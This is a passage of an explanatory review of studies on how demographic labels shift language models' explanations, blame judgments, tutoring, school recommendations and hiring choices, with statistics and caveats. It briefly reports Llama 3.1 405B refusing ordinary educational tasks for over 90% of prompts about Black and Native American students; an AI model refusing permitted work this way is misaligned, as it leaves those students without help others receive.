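The result for women depends on the outcome, because explaining an outcome by an internal cause credits the person for a success but blames them for a failure. The researchers note that the greater blame for White people runs counter to real-world power relations. The results show that labels can change an explanation, but who benefits depends on the model, the setting and the other people in the prompt. A company therefore could not safely correct for the bias by assuming it always hurts the same groups.

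The prompt about Mei also contains nothing about how she prepared or how hard the questions were, so there is no correct answer to compare with the model's. The model can choose only among the four fixed causes.

For a manager choosing between two employees, the experiment's biggest gaps are that no label stated age, income or seniority, and no prompt asked who should get training or a promotion. Raj and colleagues warn that biased explanations could affect hiring and education, but they did not test whether a model that attributes someone's failure to ability also recommends giving that person less.

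### Who gets the blame in a conflict

A larger and more consistent effect appears when models judge blame in everyday conflicts. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's and the other person's gender (man or woman). Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

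In one post, the writer refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree doesn't seem worth the extra rent and debt. All four models sided with the writer when both partners were men, but three of them blamed him when his partner was a woman.

Switching one person's gender changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes were random, since GPT-5 mini's verdict matched its most common one 90% to 93% of the time when the same prompts were repeated. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a gender effect. Between 64% and 73% of all changes favoured women, whereas random changes should favour women and men about equally. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men, a net difference equal to 4.8% of all comparisons.

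The researchers also estimated how gender changed the odds of blame, meaning the chance that the model blames the writer divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds were between 9% and 52% lower if the writer was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high if the *other* person was a woman. These increases look large beside the net effect of 4.8% because most writers were very unlikely to be blamed in the first place. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 1% chance of blame to about 8.5%.

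Changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex couple, or the reverse, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romantic relationships. The other person's gender still mattered in all four models, but changing it now multiplied the odds by only about 2.1 to 4.2. The writer's gender had a clear effect in three models and a borderline one in Qwen.

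To explore the reasons, the researchers asked the models to rate the other person on several ten-point scales. The models rated women 0.34 to 0.55 points lower than men for responsibility for the conflict and slightly lower for control over the situation. They rated women higher for sympathy, harm suffered and reasonableness. In most models, the larger the increases on these three scales, the more likely the verdict was to turn against the writer. However, the models gave these ratings in separate prompts, so we can't tell from them what caused the verdicts.

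If the same pattern holds in the workplace, then when a manager asks whether one employee treated another badly, the label on the other employee may affect the model's answer more than the label on the employee under review. A test that changes only the label on the employee under review could miss this larger effect.

### Changing the role instead of the group

Models can also change their explanation when the label describes a role in the events. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 accounts of an AI system failing at a task for ambiguous reasons. They told a model either that it had done the task itself or that it was reviewing someone else's work, and made it choose between an internal and an external cause.

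Switching a model's role between the one who failed and the reviewer changed the cause it chose in 6% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the failed task involved a human or only AI systems. Most changes followed the actor–observer pattern that psychologists describe in people. In the accounts involving only AI systems, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its answer in 39 of 100 cases. In 31 of these, it attributed the failure to circumstances when it was in the failing role and to the other system when it was the reviewer. The role assigned in a prompt can therefore change a model's explanation even without a demographic label.

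### From causes to credit and reasons

A model that often explains success by effort, as Qwen and Llama did, may still not give the most reward to the person who tried hardest. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to divide responsibility and rewards among people working together. The models mostly went by how much each person had actually contributed, while humans gave weight to how hard people tried or could have tried. The experiment did not vary demographic labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models agreed more with human judgments of responsibility and blame. Its overall scores cannot be used to detect a gender effect, because its controlled scenarios assigned names and genders at random.

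*A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2026) separates the reason from the recommendation more directly, by giving models two answers that make the same recommendation for different reasons. In one case, someone needs help to get a stamp from the top of a cupboard, and both answers recommend asking Lucas, a Dutch man. The reason in one answer is an assumption that he is tall because he is Dutch, and the reason in the other is that he is standing closer. The model has to pick the unbiased answer, using a definition of bias in the prompt.

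Claude 4 Sonnet did so 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 98.1%. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3-30B that answers immediately scored 48.1%, while a version that reasons first scored 95.8%. Checking only the recommendation would reveal nothing wrong in any of these cases. But the test had just 27 basic cases, each with eight variants, and the Qwen version that answers immediately was inconsistent across the variants in 24 of them. Its low score may reflect difficulty with the task more than a preference for biased reasons. The test also measures whether a model can recognise a biased reason, not how often it would write one.

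## Experiments on judging students and recommending support

School counsellors have to explain why a pupil is struggling and decide what the school should do about it. Adamczyk and colleagues gave both tasks to six language models. Their school-counselling study is therefore closer to the manager's problem than the experiment by Raj and colleagues, who asked only for explanations.

Each prompt told the model that it was a counsellor with 15 years of experience, described one pupil and asked one multiple-choice question. The model had to reply with a single letter and give no reasons. Eight of the 14 labels combined an ethnic group with a gender, such as "Hispanic male". Four stated income or class (low-income, working-class, middle-class and affluent). The last two, "first-generation" and immigrant family, covered what the researchers call immigration background. American colleges also use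 "first-generation" for students who are the first in their family to attend college, so the models may have read the label that way instead.

The researchers devised ten situations, such as course placement and poor attendance. For each one they wrote ten descriptions at each of nine levels of detail, which makes 900. Every description came in 15 versions (14 labels and the control) with three questions about each, so each model gave 40,500 answers and the six together gave 243,000. These are the main questions:

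| Question | Lowest answer (1) | Highest answer (4) | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort attribution | Lack of effort | External factors | Academic support, attendance, behaviour, discipline |
| Urgency of intervention | Only monitor | Act immediately | Attendance, behaviour |
| Suitable class | Remedial | Advanced | Course placement, gifted identification |
| Future career | Service industry | Professional career | College counselling, graduation planning |

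The course placement and gifted identification situations use the same three questions, about the suitable class, the pupil's potential and the chance of success. In these and four other situations, the three answers about a pupil tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into one score. In the four situations where they asked about effort, the answers were less consistent with each other, and they analysed the questions separately.

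The study's main count, 111 significant results out of 756, comes only from the six averaged situations (6 situations × 9 levels of detail × 14 labels). These situations concern matters such as a pupil's potential, prospects and placement, and none measures explanations. Adamczyk and colleagues report findings on explanations separately but discuss none on urgency, the question closest to deciding who should get help first.

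### What models assume from a label alone

At the lowest level of detail, the prompt gave only the label and the purpose of the evaluation. The income labels then had large effects, shown here as differences from the control:

| Situation | Low-income | Affluent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | −0.59 | +0.39 | 0.98 |
| College counselling | −0.42 | +0.47 | 0.89 |

Changing "low-income" to "affluent" moved the graduation-planning score by about a third of the scale's 3-point range. The models also recommended advanced classes and gifted programmes more often for affluent pupils, and predicted that low-income and working-class parents would be less involved with the school.

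Part of the gap may reflect a real statistical difference. The graduation-planning score averages answers about the pupil's future career, potential and chance of success. If a model knows nothing about two pupils except their families' incomes, a lower forecast for the poorer one could be accurate on average. But one of the college-counselling questions asked for a recommendation, on a scale from joining the workforce (1) to attending a good university (4). A counsellor who recommends a less ambitious path to a poorer pupil because of such a forecast helps to make the forecast come true.

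Several ethnic labels raised the scores. With only a label, Asian girls scored 0.36 above the control in college counselling, and African American girls scored 0.37 above it. In the parent-meeting situation, Asian girls scored 0.51 above the control and Asian boys 0.46 above it. However, Hispanic boys scored 0.36 below the control for extracurricular activities and 0.28 below it for gifted identification. With only a label, pupils from immigrant families scored 0.34 below the control for gifted identification.

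Teachers, too, tend to expect more of Asian pupils in mathematics. But earlier research found that teachers underestimate African American pupils, so the models don't simply reproduce teachers' biases. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some training against bias overcorrected.

### How detail changes the effect

The other eight levels of detail added different kinds of information. Grade averages in American schools usually run from 0 to 4.

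| Type of description | Examples |
|---|---|
| Background only | A typical student in the third year at the school |
| Vague praise or criticism | Hardworking and engaged, or inconsistent and sometimes disengaged |
| Average, strong or weak figures | Grade average 2.8 and attendance 88%, or 3.8 and 96%, or 1.9 and 72% |
| Figures that conflict with teachers' opinions | Grade average 3.6 but unmotivated, or 2.1 but brilliant and facing difficulties at the time |

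Labels changed the score by an average of 0.19 points in either direction when the description was vague and by 0.07 when it contained concrete figures. For the income and class labels, the average effect fell from 0.31 with only a label to 0.08 with average figures. For the ethnic labels, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Even these smaller effects may be overestimates, because chance differences don't cancel out in an average that ignores direction, so it would be above zero even if the labels had no effect.

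The effect probably dropped because a model given a grade average no longer has to guess a pupil's academic performance from the label. Very strong or weak figures can also hide the label's effect by pushing every pupil's score to the same end of the scale. But the effect also shrank with middling figures, which leave room for the score to move either way.

Vague criticism produced some of the largest effects in the study. When teachers called the pupil inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, nearly every label raised the score. In gifted identification, African American boys scored 0.56 above the control and Asian girls 0.52 above it. Labels for White pupils also raised scores, so the effect was not limited to minorities. The models may have given less weight to the criticism when the prompt mentioned any background, much as any name could shift a score in Webster's audit.

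An experiment with people suggests that ambiguous evidence can strengthen a label's effect. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, showed Princeton students a film of a nine-year-old girl called Hannah in either a wealthy suburb or a poor part of a city. Students who saw only this film rated her ability close to her grade level in both cases. Others also watched her take a test in which she got some easy and some hard questions right and missed others of both kinds. Those who believed she came from a wealthy background rated her well above her grade level, those who believed she came from a poor one rated her below it, and both groups cited the same test as evidence.

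The language models, by contrast, made large distinctions based on the label alone, possibly because they had to pick one of four letters and couldn't answer that they knew too little. In both studies, loose impressions did little to stop a label from influencing judgments. A manager who adds "a bit inconsistent lately" to a prompt may not be giving the model better evidence.

The form of the information may also matter. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a short demographic profile at the start of the prompt shifted seven models' answers towards those of a typical group member. Statistical tests linked the shift to the demographic details in five of the models. Giving the models a history of earlier conversation partly reversed the shift.

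Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for children, applies similar reasoning to schools. Its *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI to write behaviour or special-education plans, because such plans should combine information from several sources over a long period, and the tools write them from much less.

### When detail reverses an explanation

On the effort question, a higher score means the models blamed the pupil less for a lack of effort. When the description vaguely praised the pupil, pupils from immigrant families scored 0.25 below the control and working-class pupils scored 0.23 below it. When the description gave average grades and attendance, the same two groups scored 0.30 and 0.29 above the control.

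For these pupils, concrete figures reversed the label's effect on the explanation and made it slightly larger. A school that checked only the placement scores would miss this and conclude that detailed records had nearly solved the problem.

Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that concrete information may activate a different kind of reasoning. However, the two descriptions differ in content as well as precision. One says the pupil works hard, and the other reports a mediocre record. The models may treat a mediocre record as more understandable in a pupil they associate with a difficult home life. Testing the effect of precision alone would require a vague and an exact description of the same record.

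### Differences between the six models

The labels affected OpenAI's GPT-5.2 least overall. Averaged over the six situations, only one of the 14 labels, "working-class", made a significant difference to its scores. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, had the widest class divide, with the lowest scores for low-income and working-class pupils and the highest for affluent ones. Google's Gemini Flash had no negative average for any label, and it gave labelled pupils the most benefit of the doubt after vague criticism.

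Adding concrete figures to the prompt did not reduce label effects in DeepSeek Reasoner. With average grades and attendance, it still scored labelled pupils 0.29 above the control, while the other models' effects shrank towards zero. It raised scores for all the ethnic groups, including White pupils, but scored middle-class and affluent pupils lower than the other models did. DeepSeek Chat, which has the same version number, stayed close to the average of the six models. A school therefore can't assume that detailed records will reduce label effects in whichever model it uses, or that test results for one model apply to another with the same version number.

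These overall averages can also hide large effects. DeepSeek Chat's average effect for low-income pupils was only −0.03, yet Adamczyk and colleagues describe it as a typical model in a study where the low-income label could lower a score by 0.59.

### Separate answers about the same pupil

The study measures explanations and recommendations but cannot show that one causes the other. Each answer came from a separate prompt, so the prompt for a recommendation did not include the model's earlier explanation. The questions about effort also concerned different situations from those about suitable classes.

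The attendance and behaviour situations match more closely, since the researchers asked about both effort and urgency for the same descriptions. They could check whether labels that make an explanation more sympathetic also make help seem more urgent. But a label could affect both answers independently, so even a strong correlation would not show that one answer influences the other.

A direct test would vary the explanation and keep the label fixed. In one prompt, a low-income pupil might miss lessons to look after a younger brother, and in another, the same pupil might miss them to play video games. If the recommendation changed, the stated cause would have affected it. The researcher could then keep the cause fixed and vary the label. If the recommendation still changed, the label would also have to affect it in some way other than by suggesting a cause.

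### How models teach labelled students

A label can change the help a pupil gets, as well as whether the model recommends help. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested 27 labels for ethnicity, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. In one task, the model chose which of several ready-made explanations, from easy to difficult, best suited the student's "experience and prior knowledge". In another, the model wrote an explanation, and the researchers estimated the school grade needed to read it.

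The prompts didn't include any information about the student's experience or knowledge, so the model could only guess these from the label. In nearly all the experiments, the income labels produced much the same pattern as the labels "beginner", "average" and "expert". GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student as swapping apples for oranges, but told a high-income student about international business and investments.

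The direction of the effect depended on the task. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for other students, contrary to the stereotype. When it wrote explanations itself, its bias on disability followed the stereotype. A test of how a model selects materials therefore may not predict how it will write them.

Weissburg and colleagues found the largest bias for income and disability, but their measure makes the sizes hard to compare. They converted each label's average level into a standard score:

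z = (average for the label − average for its category) ÷ standard deviation within the category

If the researchers applied the formula exactly as printed, their ranking does not show that income changed the difficulty by more levels than religion or gender did. For example, three income labels with average levels of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 would get the same z-scores (−1.22, 0 and 1.22) as three religious labels with averages of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, although the gaps between the religious averages are ten times as large.

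Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation for more than 90% of the prompts about "black" and "native american" students, but for fewer than 20% of the prompts with any other label. The researchers removed these refusals before calculating the scores, so the scores don't reflect one of the clearest differences in treatment.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole tutoring conversations, which involve more decisions than the written feedback that *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examines. Five models tutored in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B, also one of the five tutors, played the same struggling, unmotivated student every time. In the main experiment, only the tutor saw the label, which stated the student's gender, first language, family income or immigrant status.

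A further model judged each of the tutor's turns on five points:

- recognising the student's mistake;
- giving away the answer;
- breaking the problem into steps;
- leaving the student with something specific to do;
- softening a correction.

Its judgments agreed well with those of three human raters. To compare two labels, the researchers looked at the two conversations about each question and ranked the differences in score by size. They then calculated

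r = (W⁺ − W⁻) ÷ (W⁺ + W⁻)

where W⁺ is the sum of the ranks that favour one label and W⁻ the sum that favours the other. If W⁺ is 60 and W⁻ is 40, r is 0.20. The researchers treated 0.10 or more, in either direction, as large enough to matter. Questions on which both students got the same score add nothing to either sum, so r can be high even if few conversations differed.

First language and immigration had the largest effects. With DeepSeek-R1-70B as the physics tutor, the average size of r over the five points was 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, but only 0.03 for gender. Each label type has 75 comparisons (five tutors, three subjects and five points). The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in 21 of them for first language, 12 for income and 10 for gender. Chance alone would produce about four per label type.

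In DeepSeek's physics lessons, the tutor asked one language group more step-by-step questions but recognised that group's mistakes less often, so a large difference does not mean that one student got worse teaching in every respect. In mathematics, labels mostly affected how tutors guided the next step, while in physics and chemistry they had more effect on the tone of corrections.

The tone of TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training as a tutor, still depended on the labels. In physics and chemistry it depended on them less than the original model's tone did, but the effect of first language grew in all three subjects, with r rising from 0.07 to 0.14 in mathematics.

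Zhao and colleagues also replaced the labels with names. Explicit labels had affected Llama 3.1 8B least, but in physics its r reached 0.21 between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. The study used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so the effect may be partly due to those particular names. In a separate test, the tutor's prompt sometimes stated the wrong gender for the student. The differences in teaching were larger with the wrong gender in 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject, so an error in a school's records could affect the help a student gets.

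A model played the student, so the experiment shows how tutors behave but not how much students learn. Real students may also react to a hint or a blunt correction in ways that change the rest of the conversation.

### When a label should count

Some differences in treatment are appropriate. A tutor might reasonably use simpler wording for a student who is still learning English, but should not overlook the student's mistakes in physics.

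The same distinction applies to income. Suppose two pupils have equally weak grades in mathematics and the school has one free tutoring place. If one pupil's family has a low income, the place will probably help that pupil more, because the other family can more easily pay for a tutor. The income label is evidence of need, but it is not a reason to put the poorer pupil in an easier class, because the grades already show how well both pupils are doing.

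Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that most tests of bias don't allow for such cases. Of the 37 they reviewed, 32 are based on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike. For guidance on when to make exceptions, they cite the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts inequalities if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Giving the tutoring place to the poorer pupil fits that principle.

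Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. They used two measures:

difference awareness = A ÷ (all questions that call for different treatment)

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F)

A is the number of times the model correctly singles out a group, and F is the number of times it singles one out when it should treat both alike. With 1,000 questions of each kind, a model that correctly singles out a group 600 times and wrongly does so 200 times scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness.

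GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B had almost perfect scores on two older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of these measures. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. A school that tells a model to ignore pupils' backgrounds might therefore get fairer course placements but lose a good basis for deciding who gets the free tutoring.

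Many of the "right" answers depend on values. For example, some questions assume that employers should make a special effort to recruit groups underrepresented in an occupation, and not everyone agrees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the question sets that match their aims.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. On four of Wang and colleagues' question sets, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But correcting a wrong first decision did not always improve the final answer. A school could make the first decision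 itself, for instance by ruling that income counts for free tutoring but not for course placement.

Models sometimes favour poorer applicants without any such rule. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, asked four small models to admit or reject 30,000 invented applicants to American colleges. Applicants who qualified for a low-income fee waiver had about 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of those with similar academic records who did not, depending on the model. When the researchers asked for reasons, the models often treated hardship as making up for weaker results. Many colleges consider hardship, but the models also rejected strong applicants who had none, which goes against the usual guidelines for weighing an applicant's circumstances.

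Low income had the opposite effect when models gave advice. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models suggested less prestigious universities to users whom the prompt described as lower-class. Mistral's suggestions for these users had a reputation score 41% lower than its suggestions for upper-class users. A cheaper or less selective university may suit some lower-class users, but a scholarship can make an expensive one affordable, and students won't apply to a university they never hear of. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so they don't show why the direction changed. Still, a school that tests a model on selection can't assume that the model's advice will follow the same pattern.

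A school can often replace the label with the fact that makes it relevant. "Has no computer at home" is a better reason to lend someone a laptop than "low-income", and it also applies to a middle-class pupil without one. Income remains relevant if a grant's rules depend on it, or if the school knows nothing more specific about the pupil's needs.

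## Experiments on choosing between matched people

The school-counselling study asked models about one pupil at a time. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, tested 20 models on 24 decisions that required choosing between two people. In 12 of them, the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, a university place or a mortgage. In the other 12, the chosen person was harmed, for instance by losing a job or a home or being blamed for a failed project.

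### Favourable and unfavourable choices

For each choice, language models wrote 50 documents, such as managers' reports on employees. A header above each document gave a name and a gender. Every model saw each pair of documents twice, in the same order but with the headers swapped, so the woman came first in one prompt and the man in the other.

| Type of choice | Header | Women chosen |
|---|---|---|
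| Favourable | Name and gender | 56.4% |
| Favourable | Name only | 54.1% |
| Unfavourable | Name and gender | 48.7% |

A model that picks the same document both times has chosen one woman and one man. The rate moves away from 50% only if the model picks the woman twice or the man twice:

share of women chosen = 0.5 + (W − M) ÷ 2

W is the share of pairs in which the model picks the woman both times, and M is the share in which it picks the man both times. If the model picks women 56.4% of the time, W is 12.8 percentage points higher than M. Random variation should add about as much to W as to M. On balance, then, the header led the model to pick the woman, whichever document she had, in about one pair in eight.

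Women had a statistically significant advantage in ten of the 12 favourable choices, including promotion. The two exceptions were medical choices about which patient should receive a donated organ and which should get treatment first. A label may matter less in medical notes because one patient is often plainly more urgent, but Rozado did not test this explanation. Each choice also had only about 2,000 decisions, so the experiment could have missed a rate of up to roughly 52%. The result also doesn't show that models ignore a patient's age or income, because the experiment didn't vary them.

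In the unfavourable choices, the models picked men slightly more often, in 51.3% of cases. The gap was significant in only one of the 12 choices, a relationship dispute in which the models tended to blame the man. This fits what Sharma and colleagues found with Reddit posts. A company that found a model picking women more often for promotions therefore couldn't assume that it would pick them less often for layoffs.

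The effects of ethnicity were much smaller. Headers described people as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white and gave them matching names. Across all the favourable decisions combined, the models chose white people slightly less often than others. The association between ethnicity and being chosen was 0.035 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It disappeared when the header gave only the name, and no model showed a significant ethnic gap in the unfavourable choices.

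### Why a choice can show a gap that scores hide

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on CVs from 70 professions, each with a man's or a woman's name. When the models had to choose between a man's and a woman's CV for a job, they chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and the preference was significant in all 22 models. When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's scores were only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the gap was not significant in any single model.

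One reason is that scores allow ties. Suppose a model gives equal scores to both CVs in 14% of pairs, and in the rest the man and the woman are equally likely to have the higher score. The scores show no gender gap. But a prompt that asks for one name forces the model to break the ties. If it always breaks them in the woman's favour, it will choose the woman in 57% of pairs (14% plus half of the other 86%).

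The comparison itself probably also adds to the woman's advantage. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would let her win only about 53% of the time. Names are one of the few clear differences between two similar CVs, so they may get more weight than in a CV read alone. People, by contrast, may hide their bias when they see a comparison, as Farrell and Frank feared.

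*FAIRE* (2025) also found small differences when models scored résumés separately and larger ones when they ranked them, but the direction depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, where 1 is first place. If each ranking compared two people, the man came first about 89% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked women higher on average, at 1.38 compared with 1.62 for men. In Rozado's study, however, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured women. The two experiments used different résumés and prompts, and their conflicting results are a reason not to describe any model as simply "pro-women" or "pro-men".

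Scoring the two employees separately may reduce the influence of a gender label, but it may also give them identical scores, so that the manager still has to choose between them.

### Who comes first in the prompt

In the CV study, the order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first CV in 63.5% of cases, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for it. The exception, an experimental reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, tended to pick the second.

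If the effects of order and gender are additive, a woman is chosen about 70% of the time when her CV comes first and about 43% of the time when it comes second. So even a model that favours women can choose a woman less than half the time if the employer's software always lists her second. Software that lists people alphabetically could repeatedly put the same person at this disadvantage.

In the 24 choices, the person listed first won 57.2% of the favourable decisions in the gender experiment, but order had little or no effect on the unfavourable ones, where the effect of gender also nearly vanished. Perhaps the documents for layoffs and evictions made it clearer which person to pick, so neither a label nor the order could change the decision. Testing this would require documents that are equally decisive in both types of choice.

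Rozado recommends running each decision several times in random order and averaging the results. A manager comparing two employees could start with one run in each order. If the model picks whoever is listed first both times, the runs don't show a usable preference between the two people.

### Removing the label

The simplest remedy for a label effect is to delete the label. The two studies by Rozado show how the gap grows with the number of gender cues:

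| Cues | CV study, women chosen | Favourable choices, women chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | not tested |
| Name | 56.9% | 54.1% |
| Name and gender field | 58.9% | 56.4% |

Deleting the gender field but leaving the names removed only about a third of the gap in favourable choices (2.3 of 6.4 percentage points). An employer who deletes "female" from a staff record but leaves "Jennifer" therefore leaves most of the gap in place.

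Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", giving each letter to equal numbers of men and women whose gender was hidden. The models then treated men and women exactly equally. This follows almost automatically from the design, because the CVs contained no other intended sign of gender. Rozado calls this a sanity check. It confirms that the names caused the gap, but not that removing names would eliminate it with real CVs.

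Real CVs also carry indirect signs of gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in *PNAS* in which six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt. After the researchers removed all direct references to gender, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. A CV written by a chatbot may therefore signal gender through its wording, and another model may later detect that signal.

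Even neutral labels that replace names can affect a model's choice. In an earlier version of the test, where all the men were "Candidate A" and all the women "Candidate B", the models chose A in 52.3% of cases. Twelve of the 22 models significantly preferred A and two preferred B. The preference for A may arise because the letters suggest a ranking. Anyone who masks names should assign the replacement labels at random.

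Redundant details can also affect the models' choices. When one of the two CVs had "he/him" or "she/her" after a name that already made the gender clear, the models chose that person 53.0% of the time. This happened for both men and women, so a test for a gender gap alone would have missed it.

### Résumé audits and the reversal

Larger audits have tested whether models show the same discrimination that field experiments have found among employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real American job advertisements. They made four pairs of applicants for each advertisement, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white.

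The models did not choose between the two. They read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the person to a telephone interview. The researchers set each model to give its most likely answer, which removes nearly all random variation. They calculated the gap as

gap = % of white applicants invited − % of Black applicants invited

and did the same for men and women in 13 of the models. A positive number favours white applicants or men.

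| Model | Release | Racial gap | Gender gap | Pairs by race with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white applicants by slightly more than 1.6 percentage points, the gap that a field experiment had found among 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, though two of these results would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

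Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to separate a gap from chance. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got an interview and c the number in which only the Black applicant did, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. For GPT-5.4 mini, b was 871 and c was 904, so χ² is only about 0.6.

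But GPT-5.4 mini changed its answer in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The changes went in both directions. A racial gap near zero shows that neither group gained overall, but one applicant in a pair could still lose an interview because of a name. The particular first name or surname may matter even where race makes no difference on average.

The seriousness of a gap also depends on the overall invitation rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo invited 91% of applicants, so most people of either race got through. The same gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because the model rejected Black applicants roughly a quarter more often than white ones. Claude 3 Haiku invited only about 25% of applicants, so its gap of 5.8 points in favour of women is large for that rate.

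The reversal "across model generations" depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023 in the study. Other models from that year might have behaved differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models from favouring white applicants to favouring Black ones, and later brought them close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit that account, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026, still favoured Black applicants by 1.60 and 1.04 points. The researchers also report that models which favour Black applicants tend to favour women, and see this as a sign of a common cause. In their published figures the correlation is only about 0.3, and it disappears without GPT-3.5 Turbo.

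*Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested the effect of post-training directly by comparing ten models before and after it. The models' hiring decisions became more alike, and the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. For post-trained models, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of demographic groups. Post-training also made the models less likely to invite older applicants. So post-training can change who gets rejected, but this comparison doesn't show that it caused the reversal by race and gender.

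Other audits support parts of the reversal. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported bias in favour of women, which they called "reverse gender hiring bias". Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes an audit using résumés and interview transcripts in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. Gaebler and colleagues found something similar with applications for teaching jobs.

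Race and gender can combine in ways that a single average hides. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a résumé experiment in which models raised the chances of Black and white women by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points and lowered those of Black men by 1.4 points. An audit that compared only Black with white applicants could have found almost no difference.

### Different jobs for men and women

One of the largest audits, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), found the opposite pattern. It used 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal to test six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all free to download. For each advertisement, the model had to recommend one of two equally qualified people, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", for an interview.

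The share of recommendations that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to balance at 41.0%. It also declined to choose in 6% of cases, while no other model did so in more than 1.5%.

The only information the prompt contains about the two people is their titles and the fact that they are equally qualified. The recommendations, like hard ratings, don't show how strong a preference is. A model that assigns "Mr." a probability of 51% for every advertisement and always outputs the more likely answer will recommend the man every time.

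To allow for this, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold until it recommended women for half of the jobs. They then asked *which* half. One of their measures, the dissimilarity index, compares how men and women are spread across occupations:

D = ½ × Σ |w − m|

The index compares each occupation's share of the model's recommendations of women with its share of the model's recommendations of men. It is 0 if the two sets of recommendations are spread across occupations in the same way, and 1 if no occupation has recommendations of both women and men. It ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma, which means that 38% of Gemma's recommendations of women would have to move to other occupations to match the spread for men.

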